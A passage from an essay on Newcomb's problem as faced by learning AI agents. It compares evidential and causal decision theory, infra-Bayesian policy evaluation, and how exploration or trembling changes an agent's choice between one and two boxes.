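A different predictor would change the result. Bell and colleagues note that in most versions of the problem, the predictor foresees the act itself with some fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomize unpredictably. An ordinary learning problem can represent that version, since the reward depends only on the act. If the predictor never errs, taking one box yields 10 and taking both yields 5, so a learner that explores will learn to take one box. Bell and colleagues think their own version is more realistic for AI, because a program can at least act pseudo-randomly, while someone who knows its source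 code can predict the probabilities it uses.

Later work has looked for agents that do better against such predictors. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) consider environments that can simulate the agent and respond to what it would do in hypothetical situations. They argue that an agent needs to reflect on itself to do well across many such environments.

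Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that assigns values to whole policies. ("Infra-Bayesian" agents value a policy by the worst result it could have under a set of hypotheses.) In their test, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box $10 or nothing. A predictor with accuracy a reads the agent's probability p of one-boxing and predicts one-boxing with probability p(2a − 1) + (1 − a). The policy's average payoff is then

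10 × [p(2a − 1) + (1 − a)] + (1 − p)

This rises with p when 10(2a − 1) > 1, that is, when a > 0.55. In simulations, the agent one-boxed above that accuracy and two-boxed below it. With Newcomb's original sums, the same calculation gives a threshold of 0.5005.

The agent one-boxed because it compared policies, whereas Bell and colleagues' learners compare acts. Its worst-case reasoning doesn't explain this success, since it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance and so had nothing to learn. It could also evaluate policies it was certain not to follow, because its model includes the predictor's response to each one. An evidential theorist could copy this by treating policies as the options, but would then need a way to determine the predictor's response to a policy with credence zero. Aryal and colleagues write that response into the model.

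### Whether randomizing makes an evidential agent causal

Results like Bell and colleagues' suggest that an evidential agent will start to choose like a causal one if it gives its options positive credence by trembling or exploring. *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT EDT* argues for a version of this, in which the two theories agree if both kinds of agent take every option with at least some minimum probability, give more than the minimum only to options that maximize their own kind of expected utility, and choose ratifiably.

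In the simplest case, the predictor knows only the agent's probabilities, and the agent knows them too. The option its random device picks then gives the agent no further evidence about the prediction. The million is equally likely whether the agent takes one box or both, so y and z no longer matter and two-boxing is better by $1,000. *Predictable Exploration* points out that unpredictable exploration is therefore a poor guide to a problem where the prediction matters.

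But the slips in the earlier calculation were unpredictable too, and near-certain one-boxing survived them. The agent didn't know which decision it had made, so its act was still evidence of the decision that the predictor had read. Unpredicted randomness makes an evidential agent causal only if the agent also knows whatever the predictor's forecast is based on:

| What the predictor foresees | P(million), given one box minus given both | Certainty that survives |
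|---|---|---|
| The final act | 1 | One-boxing |
| The decision, before any slip | From 0 to 1 − 2e, depending on q | Either |
| Only the probabilities | 0 | Two-boxing |

An evidential theorist can reply that a good predictor should foresee the randomization as well. Skyrms allows for demons that can predict the outcome of a random choice, and this isn't far-fetched for a computer program, since a predictor with the code and the random-number generator's seed could work out when the program was going to explore. The opaque box would then be empty whenever the program two-boxed to explore, so exploration would support one-boxing. The reply is less convincing for slips caused by cosmic rays, unless the predictor can foresee those too.

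The usual description of the problem doesn't specify which predictor the agent faces. At the upper tie with e = 0.01, the predictor is right about the final act 99% of the time, like the predictor at the start. But its mistakes come when the agent slips, so it is right only about 0.1% of the time when the agent takes both boxes. With "a 99% reliable predictor", two-boxing could therefore be worth $11,000 or almost $1,000,000, and an agent that nearly always one-boxes would see almost no difference between the two predictors' records.

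There is no record to check for trembles that never happen, so the modeller has to decide whether the predictor would have foreseen them. That decision fixes y and z as directly as writing them into a Popper function would. The reply can still be correct, because someone who trusts the predictor about any act the agent might perform should trust it about mistaken acts too. But since the modeller has already assumed what the trembles were supposed to show, they don't provide independent support for one-boxing.

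Making the randomization predictable can also bring back the original difficulty. *Predictable Exploration* considers having the agent explore on a schedule that others can foresee, so that it learns what happens when it takes an option reliably. If the agent can foresee the schedule too, it assigns credence zero to the option it won't take.

A perfect predictor can have the same effect without any schedule. In a version of the problem in *CDT EDT UDT*, both boxes are transparent, the small one holds $100, and the large one holds $1,000 only if a perfect simulation of the agent left the small box behind. According to the post, the predictor's perfection forces the agent to have a credence of zero even if its policy is to explore. An agent that sees both boxes full, and is sure it isn't the simulation, can infer that it will take only the large one, so taking both has credence zero. To value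 that option, it has to stop trusting either the predictor or what it sees. If it keeps trusting what it sees, taking both boxes is worth $1,100, more than the $1,000 it is certain to take.
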